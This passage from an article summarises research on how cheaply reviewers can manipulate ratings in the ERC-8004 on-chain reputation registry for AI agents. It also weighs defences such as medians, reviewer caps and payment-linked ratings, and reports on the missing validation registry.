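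Real agents usually need fewer top ratings, because most have few ratings and many already score well. Among tags that seemed to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one more top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

A rival can use the same method to lower a score. If the lowest possible rating is zero, pulling a provider with *n* ratings averaging *m* down to a threshold τ takes *n*(*m* − τ)/τ zeros. A provider with 1,000 ratings averaging 95 would fall below the cautious client's threshold of 86 after 105 zeros, which cost 28 cents on Base.

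The researchers compare these costs with the x402 payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute, the median total was 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a rating. An attacker wouldn't necessarily profit, since nobody has shown that a better score brings an agent more business. The researchers leave the effect on clients' decisions to later work. The low median also suggests that most of these agents had very little to steal.

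### Medians and caps

The median, the middle rating when all are in order, resists a single extreme rating. An attacker has to supply about half of the ratings to control it, which may not be hard when each rating costs a fraction of a cent. Suppose the provider has ten honest ratings of 70. Eleven fake ratings of 100 raise the median to 100. If 100 is the highest possible rating, an attacker needs 20 fakes to raise the average even to 90, so the median is easier to manipulate in this case.

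The median also discards information that clients need. If clients rate a sound bug report 100 and an unsound one 0, a provider whose reports are sound 60% of the time has a median of 100, the same as a provider that never fails. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. It keeps more of the information but stops working once fake ratings outnumber the ratings it leaves out.

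Another defence is to cap how much each reviewer counts. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times, and a cap of one rating per reviewer would leave only one. The reviewer's operator could respond by opening 1,181 accounts. A cap for each funding source would make that harder, but thousands of strangers who fund their accounts from the same exchange might then count as one reviewer. A cap for each principal would be fairer, but it needs identity binding that ERC-8004 does not require.

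### Raw signals and outside scores

The designers never claimed that an average of all ratings would be trustworthy. In the second draft, they described the protocol's contribution as to "make signals public and use the same schema", and they expected other parties to build reputation systems on top. Singh adds that participants in the early discussion feared a single official score would encourage monopoly and gaming. The deployed contract computes an average only if the client supplies a list of reviewers, which was optional in the second draft.

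This is a reasonable defence of the design, but requesting ratings only from reliable reviewers requires a client to know who they are. The designers expected services that rate the reviewers to emerge, but the researchers found that these did not yet exist.

Outside scoring services also have to use the same ratings. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to combine an agent's records from several blockchains, halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight to the score of an agent with 1,024 or more. An operator could buy 1,024 ratings on Base for about $2.76. TAP also adds a bonus of up to 20% for agents with records on several blockchains, which an operator could obtain almost as cheaply. Its penalties stay on an agent's record, but they apply only after somebody detects the fraud.

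A scoring service could ignore every rating that lacks proof of payment. On Base, this would leave at most 0.6% of the ratings, or roughly 700 for the whole blockchain. No formula can extract much information from so little data, so a useful service would probably have to collect its own evidence, for example by testing agents or analysing payments.

### Six recommendations

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* ends with six proposals for the next version of the standard. The table lists each proposal and adds a problem it would leave unsolved.

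| Proposal | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Define one test for whether an agent is active, and hide agents that fail | An active agent may still do bad work |
| Give every tag a unit and a range, with one standard tag for overall quality | Reviewers can still lie on the right scale |
| Use a median or trimmed mean, limit values and cap each reviewer | Operators can create more reviewers |
| Link each rating to a payment or an attested task, or at least mark those that have a link | Operators can pay their own agents |
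| Make ratings cost more as their influence grows, through stakes or payment volume | Somebody has to settle disputes over stakes |
| Limit influence per principal or funding group, and ban owners' groups from rating their own agents | Operators can fund reviewers from separate sources |

Some developers have already adopted parts of the proposals. One alternative version of the contracts limits all ratings to 0–100, and a service called Helixa computes its own score instead of using the registry's average. Clients benefit only if they use one of these. The researchers have not built or tested the full set.

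Linking ratings to payments looks the most valuable, although it works far better against slander than against self-praise. If every rating required a $50 purchase from the provider, the rival that gave 105 zeros would have to spend $5,250 instead of 28 cents, and the provider would receive the money. An operator praising its own agent would be paying itself, so it would still lose only the fees. A payment requirement would therefore restore the old permission's main benefit, keeping out reviewers that had never hired the provider. The price has to be substantial, though, because if the provider also sells a one-cent service, the rival can buy that 105 times, unless ratings count in proportion to the amount paid.

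### The missing validation registry

The researchers found no validation registry on any of the three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs*, a list of deployments updated in April, describes it as available only on test networks while a working group finished the hardware attestation procedure. 0G Labs (2026) reported that the official project added its blockchain on 11 June, again with only the identity and reputation registries. By 9 September, those two were running on more than twenty networks. Singh wrote then that the validation registry was still not part of the official release because the designers had withdrawn it to rework it with specialists in attested hardware.

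Developers have tried the idea on test networks, where the money has no value. In Ethereum's public discussion, the team behind AgentChain described an adapter that connects the validation registry to a dispute game like Truebit's. Anyone has 24 hours to challenge a result. Each round divides the computation into eight parts instead of two, so a disagreement over four billion steps takes 11 rounds. The team had submitted one trial request, which suggests that the software can start a dispute but doesn't show whether validators would be honest with real money at stake.

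Clients that need validation now have to get it from a particular company. Singh gives the example of EigenCloud, which combines ERC-8004 identities with its own system for verifying computation. Clients cannot look up results from every validator in one official public record, which the third registry was meant to provide.

The January 2026 revision changed the design of that registry. Every request must now include a hash of the material, and a client that looks up a result also gets the hash of the validator's evidence. The feedback rules seem to have changed little since then. In September, Singh described a draft standard in which any outsider could still rate any agent without proof of a deal.

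A working validation registry could also improve the ratings. AgentChain's adapter would record each dispute's outcome in the validation registry and add a matching rating to the reputation registry, so each of these ratings would be backed by an execution check.
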